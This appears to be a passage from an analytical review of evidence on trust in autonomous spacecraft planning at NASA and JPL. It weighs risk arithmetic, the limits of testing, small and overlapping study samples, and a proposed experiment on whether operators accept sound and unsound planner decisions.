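Neither Amini and colleagues nor the AIAA summary reports a survey of proposal reviewers, so evidence about reviewers has to come from elsewhere, including the record of earlier promises. Amini and colleagues quote a 1980 report by a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan. The report called NASA's use of computer science "conservative and unimaginative" and predicted that autonomous mission control could reduce operating costs to 1% of their 1975 level by 2000, which did not happen.

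More recent results also give reviewers good reason to expect a smaller gain in flight than in a trial. In a trial on Earth that Amini and colleagues cite, a rover that worked from broad goals needed 80% fewer sols to complete a campaign. Perseverance's planner has increased science productivity by about 10%. The comparison is rough because the two systems have different abilities.

Autonomy that increases a mission's science by 10% still reduces the expected total if it adds more than about a 9% chance of losing the vehicle before it returns any data. NASA would need about 32 similar missions without a loss to rule out a loss rate that high with 95% confidence from flights alone. Ground tests can provide much of the missing evidence, but the AIAA participants acknowledged that engineers cannot test every scenario, have little data for checking their models and cannot inspect a spacecraft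 after launch.

The participants also defended reusing what has worked as a proven way to manage risk. They did not know whether missions look alike because the designs are the best available or because designers stay with what is familiar. JPL found that autonomy requires new ground tools, and that operators are unlikely to adopt a tool if someone must first build new models for it. Reviewers therefore have reason to ask whether a proposal that counts the extra science also counts the cost of this work.

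The trust gap makes it hard to decide how much assurance to require. *Assured Autonomy* warns that requirements that are too weak endanger people now, while overly strict ones hold back useful technology. Reviewers can more easily see when requirements are too weak, because a lost spacecraft leads to an inquiry and a missed observation usually does not.

### Few people, mostly from one laboratory

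The interviews and the two simulations had 24 participants in total, though some people may have been counted more than once. Almost all worked at JPL. Even four independent successes by the outsiders in the first simulation would be weak evidence about other operators, and the evidence is weaker still because the outsiders worked as a group with help from two members of the research team.

The studies are also not fully independent of each other. Scott Davidoff of JPL co-wrote both the interview study and the papers on the simulations. AIAA names seven people as chairs, facilitators or contributors for its workshop, and three of them had co-written the white paper by Amini and colleagues. The studies may agree about the barriers partly because the same people were repeating their views.

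Most of the findings are based on what people said, and participants in the simulations did not risk losing a real spacecraft. Continued use in flight, as on EO-1 and Perseverance, is better evidence that operators are willing to rely on a planner, but it does not show whether they rely on it in the right cases.

Researchers could measure that by showing operators 40 sound decisions and 10 unsound ones, with and without explanations, and asking which they would accept. Suppose explanations increased the sound decisions accepted from 28 to 36 and the unsound ones from two to six. A questionnaire might record this as a gain in trust, but whether it was an improvement would depend on how serious the four additional mistakes were.
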